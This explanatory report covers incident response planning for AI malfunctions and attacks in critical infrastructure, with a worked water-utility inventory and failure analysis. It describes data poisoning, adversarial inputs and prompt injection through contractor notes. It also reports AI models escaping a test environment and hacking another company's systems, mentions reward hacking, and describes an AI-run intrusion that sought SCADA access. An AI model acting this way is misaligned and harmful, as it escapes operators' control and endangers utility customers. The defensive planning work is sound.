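# Incident response planning for AI failures and attacks in critical infrastructure

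## Industrial control, incident response and the four kinds of AI incident

An incident response plan sets out who does what when people suspect that a system has failed or come under attack, from the first alarm to recovery and reporting. Operators of critical infrastructure (electricity, water, transport and similar services) write these plans mainly for computer intrusions and keep separate safety procedures for the plant. Some operators now use artificial intelligence (AI), for instance to predict when a machine will wear out or to flag odd readings. An AI component can fail without being attacked, and attackers can tamper with it or use AI of their own. Planning for AI incidents means extending both the response plan and the safety procedures to cover these cases.

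Nobody has a good count of how many critical infrastructure operators use AI. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US government reports and sector literature but could not establish how many organisations in finance, energy and water use it, or for what. They did find that these sectors have long used older predictive models.

### Operational technology

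The most important equipment here is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. A typical example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps or valves according to a stored program. Railway control systems and the systems that run the heating in large buildings are also OT.

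Office security staff worry first about the confidentiality and integrity of data. For industrial plants, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts human safety first and protection of the process second. Among the usual security goals, it ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality. This is because plants run physical processes. Stopped pumps, for example, would disrupt a water company much sooner than copied pump schedules would.

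This takes away several of an IT responder's usual options. Rebooting a machine is often unacceptable in OT, because the process behind it runs continuously and engineers schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Software updates need testing by the vendor and then by the plant. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and may not have enough memory to run security software. NIST also says that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Switching the AI off is therefore a sound response only where something else can run the process.

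### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's devices and networks with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the machinery up to the head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) has the most useful mapping of AI uses to these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. The table gives one of its examples for each level.

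| Purdue level | Typical equipment | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Sensor readings become training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model on the controller spots anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems for one process or line | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
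| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, which are databases of past readings | A model predicts which machines need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT systems | Language models and AI agents streamline work that joins business and engineering |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive machine-learning models, which turn readings into forecasts or classifications. Large language models, which respond to text with text, and AI agents, which use those models to take actions on their own, are mostly at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data exported from the plant. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI inside OT in the use cases they reviewed.

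That separation is weaker than it looks. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that this AI may need an internet connection to work. A plant can therefore end up with AI that nobody chose to buy. The level also affects how quickly a problem can escalate. A person normally reviews a level 3 maintenance forecast before anyone touches a machine, but the agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators are aware of it.

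### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of plant safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Control engineers usually mean this when they say "safety", and it has little to do with how AI companies use the word.

Its best-known device is the safety instrumented system, separate protective equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. The system consists of sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with the limit, and a final element such as a valve. If the pressure in a vessel passes a preset value, for example, the logic solver opens a relief valve, whatever the ordinary control system is doing. Engineers traditionally keep the two systems physically and logically apart so that a fault in one can't disable the other, though NIST describes newer designs in which they exchange data or even share a device.

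If an AI component in the ordinary control system is badly wrong, the protective system will therefore still act, provided the AI cannot reach it. However, safety instrumented systems in the strict sense are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, so a water or rail operator may not have one. They also respond only to hazards that engineers identified in advance and gave a threshold. For example, they will not trip if a model slowly wears out a generator while every reading stays within bounds. CISA and its partners write that operators "almost certainly" should not let a language model make the safety decision itself.

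### The incident response cycle

For the response to a computer incident, the standard American reference is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. Its 2012 revision drew the work as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The third revision, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, replaces the circle with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework:

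- Govern: set the strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk, including who holds which authority.
- Identify: understand what the organisation has and what threatens it.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on a detected incident.
- Recover: restore the affected equipment and operations.

The first three functions replace "preparation". They are the organisation's everyday risk management and run all the time, whereas preparation ended when an incident began. Detect, respond and recover deal with the incident itself. The old post-incident phase is now an "improvement" category within identify, and it takes in lessons from every other function continuously. Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to a change in incidents. When NIST drew the circle, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish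 with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before applying a lesson that might stop the next intrusion.

The revision gives much less step-by-step instruction than its predecessor because the technical details change too quickly for a fixed document. Those details belong in playbooks, which are the procedures an organisation keeps within its plan for particular types of incident. The revision also lets organisations keep using four phases if that suits them.

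The word "incident" is difficult to apply to AI. Nelson and colleagues use a definition that centres on events that jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority", or that break the law or security policy, and all seven of their examples involve an attacker. A forecasting model that has become inaccurate without being attacked doesn't obviously qualify, even if the plant is about to lose a generator because of it.

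### Four kinds of incident

CISA's guidance describes a fictional plant that wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, using sensor readings and maintenance records. This example can illustrate the first two kinds of incident.

An *AI malfunction* is wrong or missing output from an AI component with no attacker involved. Suppose the plant switches the generator from steady running to frequent starts and stops. The training data contain nothing like that, so the forecasts get worse. This loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from the training data is called drift. The fictional assessment lists the risk that staff replace equipment too early. Replacing it too late seems worse, because the generator then fails without the 30 days of warning.

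Suppose an intruder gains access to the historian and relabels months of readings from a failing bearing as healthy, shortly before the vendor retrains the model. This is an *attack on an AI system*, meaning deliberate interference with a model, its data, its inputs or the software around it. The intruder has used data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from so that it behaves as the attacker wants. An adversarial input, such as a slightly altered sensor signal, is crafted to make a model give a wrong output during use, without changing the model itself. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text, such as a contractor's maintenance report, for a language model to read and follow. The drifted model and the poisoned one may look identical in the control room, because both report that the generator is healthy.

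An *uninstructed agent action* is a significant action by an AI agent that breaks its limits and that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. The best-known case happened outside infrastructure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company's systems. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) stresses that no human had directed them to do this. For a plant, the obvious worry is an agent that moves equipment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) formally defines uninstructed actions and gives unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators as one example. An agent with permission to schedule pump maintenance would fit the definition if it started running the pumps. If a prompt injection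 caused it to do so, the agencies would count the action as instructed, and the case would be an attack on an AI system.

In late 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence (SI)" where most people write "AI", as in the title of that document. Only the vocabulary has changed, so "SI agent" in these documents means "AI agent". *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) covers the same ten practices but uses the term "AI".

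In an *AI-run intrusion* the attacker's AI agents carry out some or all of the steps of a break-in. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes one at a Mexican water and drainage utility, during a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. The attacker thoroughly compromised the office network and then tried to cross into OT. According to OffSeq's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude picked out a SCADA management interface without being explicitly told to look for one. The attacker then tried a password spray (a few likely passwords against many accounts), but it failed, and the attacker reached no control systems.

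In August 2026, US agencies warned of hackers preparing attacks on Siemens PLCs with AI-generated scripts (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). If people use AI to write their tools but run them by hand, the intrusion is ordinary, though perhaps faster, rather than AI-run.

### How the four fit NIST's two categories

NIST has a coarser scheme with two categories, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* at a workshop on 14 May 2026. "AI under attack" covers incidents in which adversaries compromise the security of an AI system, so the AI is the object of the incident. "Misuse or malfunction" covers other harm from the use or failure of AI, with the AI as the subject.

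Attacks on AI systems go in the first category and the other three kinds of incident go in the second, which explicitly names AI malfunctions. AI-run intrusions are misuse, and Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state using accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. Uninstructed agent actions fit less well. Raunak and Cihon's closest example is "reward hacking", in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way nobody wanted, and they classify it as malfunction. By November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed "unintended actions" separately from misuse and malfunction.

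The two categories make sense for an agency deciding which guidance to write. They are less useful to a shift supervisor, because the second combines events that require different first steps: bypassing a model, stopping an agent, or removing an intruder. An intrusion can also happen at a utility that uses no AI. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, raised that case at the workshop and asked what guidance would suit it. Other two-way splits have the same problem with different events. Crichton and colleagues separated malicious use of AI from vulnerabilities and failures in deployed AI, which puts the poisoned generator model and the drifted one in the same category.

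### Why AI strains an ordinary plan

Responders usually start diagnosing faulty software by repeating the input that made it fail, but this may not reproduce a language model's failure. CISA explains that developers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. A rerun without the failure is therefore weak evidence that the model is working properly. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise name the nondeterminism of agents as one reason that established practice needs additions. The problem mostly affects the upper Purdue levels, since a predictive model on a controller will normally give the same output for exactly the same readings.

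Even a fault that repeats may not come from a software bug. With drift or data poisoning, the code can be correct and the cause can be in the data, possibly data collected months earlier. Reinstalling the software does not fix such a fault, and retraining on the same data brings it back. It is also hard to work out why a model produced a particular output, and CISA lists this difficulty among the factors that lengthen recovery.

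An AI model can also fail by producing wrong output that looks normal. Unlike a failed pump or a crashed server, it can keep running and producing numbers in the expected range. Language models can also hallucinate, meaning they fabricate plausible but false answers. OT engineers have dealt with false readings before. NIST's list of incidents a plant may face includes inaccurate information sent to operators to hide an unauthorised change or provoke a wrong action. An AI model can produce false information without an attacker. Staff who depend on the model may also miss problems that it misses, so CISA recommends training them to check its output against an independent source, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading, or what they can see and hear themselves.

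## What published guidance asks of operators, and what it leaves out

Since 2024, governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published about ten documents that an operator could use to extend its incident response plan to AI. All are voluntary, although separate laws may require an operator to report an incident. They all recommend including AI in the plan, but they differ on what counts as an incident and offer few step-by-step instructions for control room staff.

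### The joint principles for AI in OT

The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partner agencies, the source of the generator example, fit a plant best because the agencies wrote them for AI in OT. Section 4.2, which fills about one of the document's 25 pages, matters most for planning. In it, the agencies tell operators to add the new ways an AI system can fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident response processes. The agencies also tell operators to update the response plan and the functional safety procedures with steps for "malicious activity directed against an AI system and AI system failure".

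Asking for both documents is sensible. If the security team updates only its own plan, a shift supervisor has no procedure for a model that fails without an attack. Engineers who update only the safety procedures may bypass the model correctly and then overwrite evidence of tampering.

The agencies give this instruction in a single sentence and don't list the steps. In the surrounding sentences, they say that incidents are inevitable and AI-enabled attacks will increase, and they point to another CISA publication for advice on sharing information. On functional safety, they note that each sector has its own safe states and procedures, and they leave operators to write new ones. The nine agencies could hardly have written a shutdown sequence for every kind of plant, but they could have included one as an example.

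A patient reader can collect more from other parts of the document:

- Any process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI.
- They should keep an inventory of AI components and of whatever relies on them, and log the inputs and outputs.
- Staff need standard procedures for incidents and training in what to do when AI output is invalid.
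- Vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and the operator should control when AI features are on or off.

The agencies don't combine these useful elements into a procedure. They don't say who orders a bypass, what evidence that person needs, or who approves the AI's return to service. They give no example of a threshold.

The worked examples have the same limit. The generator assessment covers the decision to buy. It sets targets (25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness) but offers no response to the one risk it names. A later example shows how to monitor a predictive maintenance system. A statistical check looks for outliers in the predicted downtime, operators see the results on their usual screens, and a log records every input and output. A plant that copied this would have a fair chance of noticing a strange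 forecast, but the example doesn't say what operators should do after that.

### Other guidance an operator may find

The US Department of Homeland Security published safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators in April 2024. It sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. The guidelines were broader than several later documents because they covered both attacks and failures without an attacker. The department wrote them under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

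For more help with "AI system failure," section 4.2 refers readers to CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (January 2025), which covers voluntary information sharing among companies and government. The playbook's definition of an incident, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, shares the "without lawful authority" wording of SP 800-61, so it covers attacks but not a model that has merely drifted.

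NIST's current guidance for incidents in general is the third revision of SP 800-61, finalised on 3 April 2025 (NIST, 2025). Most newer AI guidance copies its six functions, but Nelson points out that the revision does not assume that the defender uses AI.

NIST is preparing a companion, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which applies the same Cybersecurity Framework to AI. One of its focus areas, "Thwart", deals with attackers who use AI. In January 2026, NIST held a workshop on the preliminary draft to inform the next one. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants raised the need for consistent AI terms, suggested more specific guidance and use cases, and questioned how stable the profile would be over time.

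The most detailed AI-specific framework comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), and its version 1.0 is dated October 2025. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026) summarises the work the framework assigns under each of NIST's six functions. To detect an incident, for instance, a security team monitors patterns in prompts and compares logs from language models, their tools and chat sessions. To recover, the team rolls back altered models, removes unsafe material from an agent's memory, and retrains if the breach involved training data. The framework also contains playbooks for particular attacks.

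The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (January 2025) is shorter and firmer in tone. Under the code, developers and organisations that deploy AI should create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) built its baseline requirements, TS 104 223, on the code. CISA and its partners list the ETSI document among the top technical standards for AI, but they warn that current international AI standards are broadly aimed at IT environments and that operators should check whether the standards apply to OT.

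NIST's reading list for its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents included two more documents: an "approach book" from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute and a guidebook from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. NIST invited speakers from both organisations. So far, the documents have served only as source material for American guidance.

The table compares the documents that bear most directly on an operator's plan.

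| Document | Date and status | Main audience | Incidents covered | What an operator should put in its plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security guidelines | April 2024; now historical | Infrastructure operators | Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, AI failures | General risk management for all three |
| CISA Collaboration Playbook | January 2025 | Companies and agencies that share threat information | Attacks on AI | How to share information about an incident |
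| UK code and ETSI TS 104 223 | 2025 | Developers and deployers of AI | Attacks on AI | A tested incident management plan and a recovery plan |
| SP 800-61, revision 3 | April 2025; final, with an update planned | Any organisation | Cybersecurity incidents in general | Roles and playbooks, with no AI-specific steps |
| CoSAI framework | October 2025; version 1.0 | Security teams | Mainly attacks on and misuse of language models | AI tasks under each of the six NIST functions |
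| Joint principles | December 2025; initial version | OT operators | Attacks on AI and AI failures | Steps for both in the response plan and the safety procedures, including bypass |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Organisations that use AI or face attackers who do | Attacks on AI and attacks with AI | Security outcomes to aim for |

### NIST's two workstreams

NIST's work on AI incidents goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims to limit the effects on critical services and infrastructure if AI systems fail. As Raunak and Cihon set out, the plan assigns NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams have standards, frameworks and best practices that include AI. It also mentions technical equipment such as "fly-away kits", which responders carry to a site.

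At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon announced two initial workstreams. One will update cybersecurity incident response practice for attacks on AI systems. The other will produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, emphasizing harm to national security and public safety. Raunak and Cihon list operational failures in critical infrastructure as an example of malfunction, so the second workstream covers a plant whose model fails on its own.

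Guidance on attacks is further along than guidance on malfunctions. People working on attacks can revise SP 800-61, which dates from 2004 and which incident response teams have long read. There is no equivalent document to revise for malfunctions.

More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to the bulletin NIST issued on 2 November 2026 to announce its report. The bulletin names an update to SP 800-61 as a key area for future work, along with possible new resources to help model developers prepare. NIST also intends to work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The bulletin gives no publication dates and mentions new readiness resources only for model developers, so an operator who needs a plan in the next year shouldn't wait for the update or the resources.

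NIST has published two other relevant documents since the workshop. The October key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, focused on agents, with comments open until 18 December. It should help a planner use the same name for an attack with the security team, the vendor and the authorities, but it doesn't cover malfunctions.

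### Does AI need its own plan?

People disagree about how much of the existing response plan still works and whether the new material should go inside it, though few argue that plans can stay as they are.

Hengesbaugh, who chairs the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advises adding an AI sub-procedure to the existing playbook rather than creating a standalone one. In a large enterprise, a separate process could create unnecessary burden and confusion, especially as AI incidents overlap with cyber, privacy and intellectual property incidents. The sub-procedure would use the same leadership team and the same way of choosing a crisis commander and bringing in outside vendors. People have already practised these arrangements in exercises and used them in real ransomware cases.

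American policy also favours adapting existing plans. The AI Action Plan calls for AI to go into "existing incident response doctrine", and CISA and its partners want operators to update the plans they have. Nelson asked the workshop a sceptical question about which example incidents would justify new guidance in SP 800-61. AI can be the victim of an attack, but Nelson also describes it as a deceiver, for instance in a more convincing phishing email, and as a force multiplier for attackers or defenders. The scepticism is reasonable for phishing, because a company that responds well to stolen passwords can use much the same procedure when AI wrote the phishing email.

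Three problems count against relying on existing practice: malfunctions that involve no intruder, evidence that the vendor holds, and the lack of safety procedures.

If a plant copies its definition of an incident from SP 800-61 or the Collaboration Playbook, a malfunction such as model drift may never activate its response plan. The plant's usual procedures for broken equipment aren't enough, because drift and poisoning can look alike at first. Staff therefore need both the engineers who can run the process without the model and the investigators who can preserve its logs. The plant could fix this by changing the plan's trigger, for example so that the plan activates whenever an AI component gives significant output that nobody can explain. This takes only a few lines and doesn't require a separate plan.

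Evidence held by vendors is also a problem, though a less new one. Companies already investigate incidents on cloud services they don't own, and CISA compares the division of responsibility for AI to the one for cloud systems. AI adds evidence that disappears quickly, and Hengesbaugh lists prompts, outputs, session context, and an agent's memory and history of tool calls. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, some of this may exist only there. CISA and its partners want cloud contracts to spell out duties for incident response and audit, and the CoSAI framework calls for contracts to define the responsibilities of model vendors. NIST still lists evidence collection as future work. A separate AI playbook would not help much, because operators would still lack access to logs that their contracts don't cover.

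The lack of safety procedures is the most serious of these problems for a plant. Hengesbaugh writes for corporations and refers to lawyers, boards, patients and job applicants. An operator could follow all of this advice, have an excellent sub-procedure in its cyber plan, and still have no instructions in the control room for running the process without the AI. CISA and its partners identify where those instructions belong, but neither they nor the general guidance on incident response supplies them.

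On this evidence, an operator should keep one incident response plan with an AI sub-procedure, and put a matching procedure for each important AI component into the functional safety documents. A completely separate AI plan would be hardest to use in the cases that are already difficult. If the generator forecasts look wrong and nobody knows why, the supervisor would have to decide whether this was an AI incident or a cyber incident before the investigation that could answer the question.

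Hengesbaugh also assumes that the organisation has a working plan to extend. Many large companies have one, but a small water utility may not, and would have to write the basic plan first.

### Guidance written for offices

The CoSAI framework is an example of how the detailed guidance available tends to focus on IT. According to Hengesbaugh's summary, much of the framework concerns prompts, chat sessions and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. A company with a customer service chatbot can use nearly all of this, but the fictional generator model has no prompts or chat sessions, and neither does most AI at Purdue levels 0 to 3. The framework's advice on poisoned training data and on restoring an earlier model would still apply, but most of its detection advice would need to be rewritten to use sensor readings, alarm limits and physical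 inspection.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, similarly complains that security for office IT and for AI models gets attention while work on how AI affects industrial operations lags far behind. Lee runs the security company Dragos, which would profit from a change in priorities, but the complaint is consistent with what CISA and its partners wrote about technical standards and with how few OT examples the guidance contains.

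Even guidance on AI agents is mainly for the companies that build or test them. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a fair concern for infrastructure, because a power company is much more likely to be affected by another organisation's agent than to train a frontier model.

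### Small operators

Almost none of this guidance is written for operators with only a few staff. The joint principles describe a governance structure that includes the chief executive, the chief information security officer, a cybersecurity team, and experts in OT, IT and AI. They recommend testing AI on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and having specialists regularly try to break it. A large electricity company could do this, but a town water utility probably could not, and the agencies don't identify a smaller set of steps to start with. Of the six contributors the agencies thank by name, five are technology and security firms, and only the oil company BP operates infrastructure. They also thank Australian infrastructure organisations without naming them.

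Crichton and colleagues found in 2024 that operators' resources strongly affected how well they could manage AI risks, and recommended programmes to give those with less more money, data and staff. For a very small operator, the most practical advice in the joint principles may be to consider whether established technology meets the need before turning to AI. A utility that can do without an AI feature, and can make the vendor switch it off, doesn't have to plan for that feature failing, though it is still exposed to attackers who use AI.

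In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, took up the resource problem in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security industry. Its 18 recommendations cover stronger basic security, AI-enabled defence for OT, and resilience during disruptions. The recommendations are addressed to Congress and the administration, so an operator can't copy them into a plan. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), they include better funding for operators with few resources, protection for old equipment that can't receive security updates, and closer cooperation between AI developers, government and infrastructure operators.

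The coalition also cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This matters for any plan that relies on reverting to manual operation, but fully manual operation is harder than bypassing one AI component. A plant that loses its AI maintenance forecasts can usually keep its conventional automation and return to fixed inspection dates. The 48-hour limit matters most when an incident also disables the automation, as a serious intrusion might.

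John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that such reports contain great advice that the industry needed 15 or 20 years ago. He argues that some old control systems can't easily be replaced, and that staff sometimes can't even isolate them from the network without serious operational problems. The coalition's report partly addresses this by calling for specific protection for equipment that can't be updated. But the criticism does apply to incident plans, because IT playbooks often start with disconnecting the affected system, which would interrupt the water supply at some plants.

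Binding rules may come, but the current proposal wouldn't reach most operators. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that the same coalition asked CISA in October for a directive on OT security. The coalition cited attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, where many of the affected devices had default passwords or none. The directive would cover OT owned by federal agencies, which use more than 8,000 buildings, but municipal water systems would still be following voluntary advice.

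More recommendations are due within days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) announces the results of a 100-day project on AI-enabled cyber disruption of functions that lives depend on. The institute says the project draws on the experience of owners and operators. It will present the findings to policymakers on 9 December.

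## Preparing: the inventory, the failure analysis, authority and contracts

Before an AI incident, an operator needs to prepare a list of the AI it runs, an analysis of how each item can fail, a written rule about who may bypass what, and contracts that oblige vendors to help. This order is easiest because the operator can only analyse components it knows about, and the analysis shows which decisions can't wait for a manager and what the plant will need from its vendors.

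The example from here on is a fictional water utility that serves 120,000 people from one treatment works, with a single operator on the night shift. It uses three AI components:

- A chlorine-dosing recommender runs on a server at the works. Every 30 minutes it proposes a dose, based on the water's flow, temperature and cloudiness and on how much chlorine remains after treatment. An operator approves or rejects each proposal on the control screen.
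- A pump-failure predictor runs in its vendor's cloud. It receives a one-way copy of vibration and power readings and ranks the utility's 60 pumps by how likely they are to fail. It can't send commands to the plant.
- A language-model agent on the office network reads fault reports and contractors' notes and drafts work orders. A maintenance supervisor releases each order before a technician sees it.

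A PLC controls the dosing pumps. It doses in proportion to flow and rejects any setting outside fixed upper and lower limits, which the AI cannot change.

### The inventory

The joint principles from CISA and its partners call for an AI inventory but include no template. The closest available is CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide to listing all types of OT equipment. It recommends 32 fields, such as IP address and serial number, but none for an AI model's version, its training data, whether it advises or acts, or what would replace it. (The "Model" field is for the manufacturer's model number.) CISA ranks the owner and the software version as medium priority. For AI, both should rank high, because the owner is the person the night shift will call, and a new version is one of the first explanations to check when output changes.

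In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM), a supplier's list of what a product contains. These elements include some of the missing fields. A responder would mainly want the model's version and the date it last changed, the outside services it exchanges data with, the origin of its training data, and the model's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so an engineer can use it to check whether the model now running is the one the plant tested.

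These elements are voluntary, and they omit one useful item, an AI system's level of autonomy. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group thought it could help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. So the operator has to record for itself whether a component advises or acts.

The fictional utility's inventory might look like this:

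| Field | Dosing recommender | Pump-failure predictor | Work-order agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Process engineer | Maintenance manager | Maintenance supervisor |
| Version | 4.2, with its hash on file | Unknown | Vendor's current language model; the utility's own instructions, version 7 |
| Data sources | Flow, temperature, cloudiness and chlorine instruments | Vibration and power readings from the historian | Fault reports, contractors' notes, pump rankings |
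| What depends on it | Chlorine dose, chemical orders | Inspection schedule, spare parts, work-order agent | Technicians' jobs, including instrument calibration |
| Advises or acts | Advises; the dose stays as it is if nobody answers | Advises | Creates drafts on its own; advises on physical work |
| Network connections | Control network, vendor's remote access | One-way link to vendor's cloud | Office network, vendor's cloud |
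| Fallback mode | PLC doses in proportion to flow, at a setting the operator chooses | Fixed inspection dates | Supervisor writes the orders |

The dependencies row takes the most work. Here, the agent is the component furthest from the water, but it drafts the orders for calibrating the chlorine analyser. If it drops one, the analyser may slowly lose accuracy, and the recommender will then base its doses on false readings. Someone who listed the three components separately would probably miss this dependency.

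This utility should also rank its chlorine analyser as high as the dosing system, because the analyser feeds the recommender and is the quickest check on it. CISA's example classification for the water sector puts chemical dosing systems in the high-criticality group and online chlorine analysers in the medium one. However, CISA built the example in virtual working sessions, without inspecting any plant, and doesn't present it as authoritative.

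The term "advises" can also be misleading. The recommender makes 48 proposals a day, and an operator who has approved thousands of good ones may stop reading them. The inventory could include the share of proposals that operators reject. If that share stays close to zero for months, either the model is excellent or operators aren't checking its proposals, and the utility should find out which by slipping an obviously wrong proposal into a training session.

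### Finding AI inside vendors' products

The three components above are easy to list because the utility chose them. AI that arrived inside a controller or a software update is harder to find. CISA and its partners give models that predict grid frequency as an example of what vendors now build into devices, and expect devices whose AI helps to engineer and modify control. A search could go as follows:

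1. Inspect the plant on foot and survey the network, which are the two halves of CISA's method for OT equipment in general. Each finds devices that the other misses.
2. Read the manuals, integrator agreements, maintenance records and configuration specifications for each product. Features sold as "predictive", "adaptive" or "self-tuning" are worth a question.
3. Look for outbound connections that nobody can explain, since built-in AI may depend on the vendor's cloud.
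4. Ask each vendor in writing whether the product contains a model, where the model runs, whether it can change a setting, and what happens when the internet connection fails. Ask for an SBOM as well.
5. Repeat the questions before every major update.

Network monitoring will not reveal a small model that runs entirely on a controller. The utility has to rely on the vendor's answer, and the vendor may not know what its own suppliers put in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) supports the SBOM request. It recommends that organisations buying or operating software ask for an SBOM, and it covers all software, including AI software and software as a service.

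A component belongs in the inventory if its output can go wrong in a way that nobody at the plant could find by reading its program. Whether it counts as AI isn't very important for incident planning, and staff may disagree about cases such as an old statistical forecast. The joint principles focus on machine learning, language models and agents, but CISA and its partners write that operators may also apply them to traditional statistical modelling and other automation.

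### The failure analysis

Engineers already analyse pumps and valves by asking how each part can fail and what would happen as a result. The same method works for AI, using five kinds of failure: silent wrong output, no output, late output, false alarms, and hostile control, in which an attacker determines what the component does. For each kind, the utility writes down the physical consequence, the sign that would reveal the failure, and the first action to take.

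| Component and failure | Physical consequence | Sign | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dosing recommender** | | | |
| Silent wrong output | Water with too little or too much chlorine reaches customers | Hand sample disagrees with the analyser, or proposals change while the water hasn't | Bypass; return to the last proven dose; sample again |
| No output | Dose stops following changes in water quality | Blank or frozen proposal | Bypass; operator sets the dose |
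| Late output | Dose suits earlier conditions | Proposal is more than 30 minutes old | Reject it; bypass if the next is late too |
| False alarms | Needless dose changes, distracted operator | Hand samples contradict low-chlorine warnings | Keep the dose; bypass if the warnings continue |
| Hostile control | Dose sits at the highest or lowest value the PLC allows | Proposals stay at a limit, or the dose changes without an approval | Bypass; call IT security |
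| **Pump-failure predictor** | | | |
| Silent wrong output | Pump fails without warning | A "healthy" pump is hot or noisy | Inspect it; return to fixed inspection dates |
| No output | No immediate effect | Ranking doesn't arrive | Return to fixed inspection dates |
| Late output | Crew arrives after the failure | Ranking has an old date | Return to fixed inspection dates |
| False alarms | Healthy pumps are out of service, leaving fewer spares | Technicians find nothing wrong | Take a vibration reading before dismantling another pump |
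| Hostile control | Wear stays hidden, or several pumps come out of service at once | Many rankings change while the readings don't | Ignore the rankings; keep spare pumps available; call IT security |
| **Work-order agent** | | | |
| Silent wrong output | Technician works on the wrong valve, or a calibration lapses | Order doesn't match the fault report or the calendar | Withdraw the order; check the others from that day |
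| No output | Repairs wait | Empty queue | Supervisor writes the orders |
| Late output | Urgent repairs wait | Fault report has no draft after an hour | Supervisor writes the urgent orders |
| False alarms | Technicians look for faults that don't exist | Order has no fault report behind it | Stop releasing drafts until someone has checked them |
| Hostile control | Technician shuts down working equipment | Unusual order that traces back to one outside document | Suspend the agent's account; keep the document; call IT security |

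A sign is useful only if it comes from a different source than the error. Suppose the chlorine analyser starts to read too high. The recommender lowers the dose, and the control screen still shows a healthy chlorine level because it uses the same analyser. A hand sample would reveal that the water is under-chlorinated, so the table lists hand samples as the sign for the failure that could hurt the most people.

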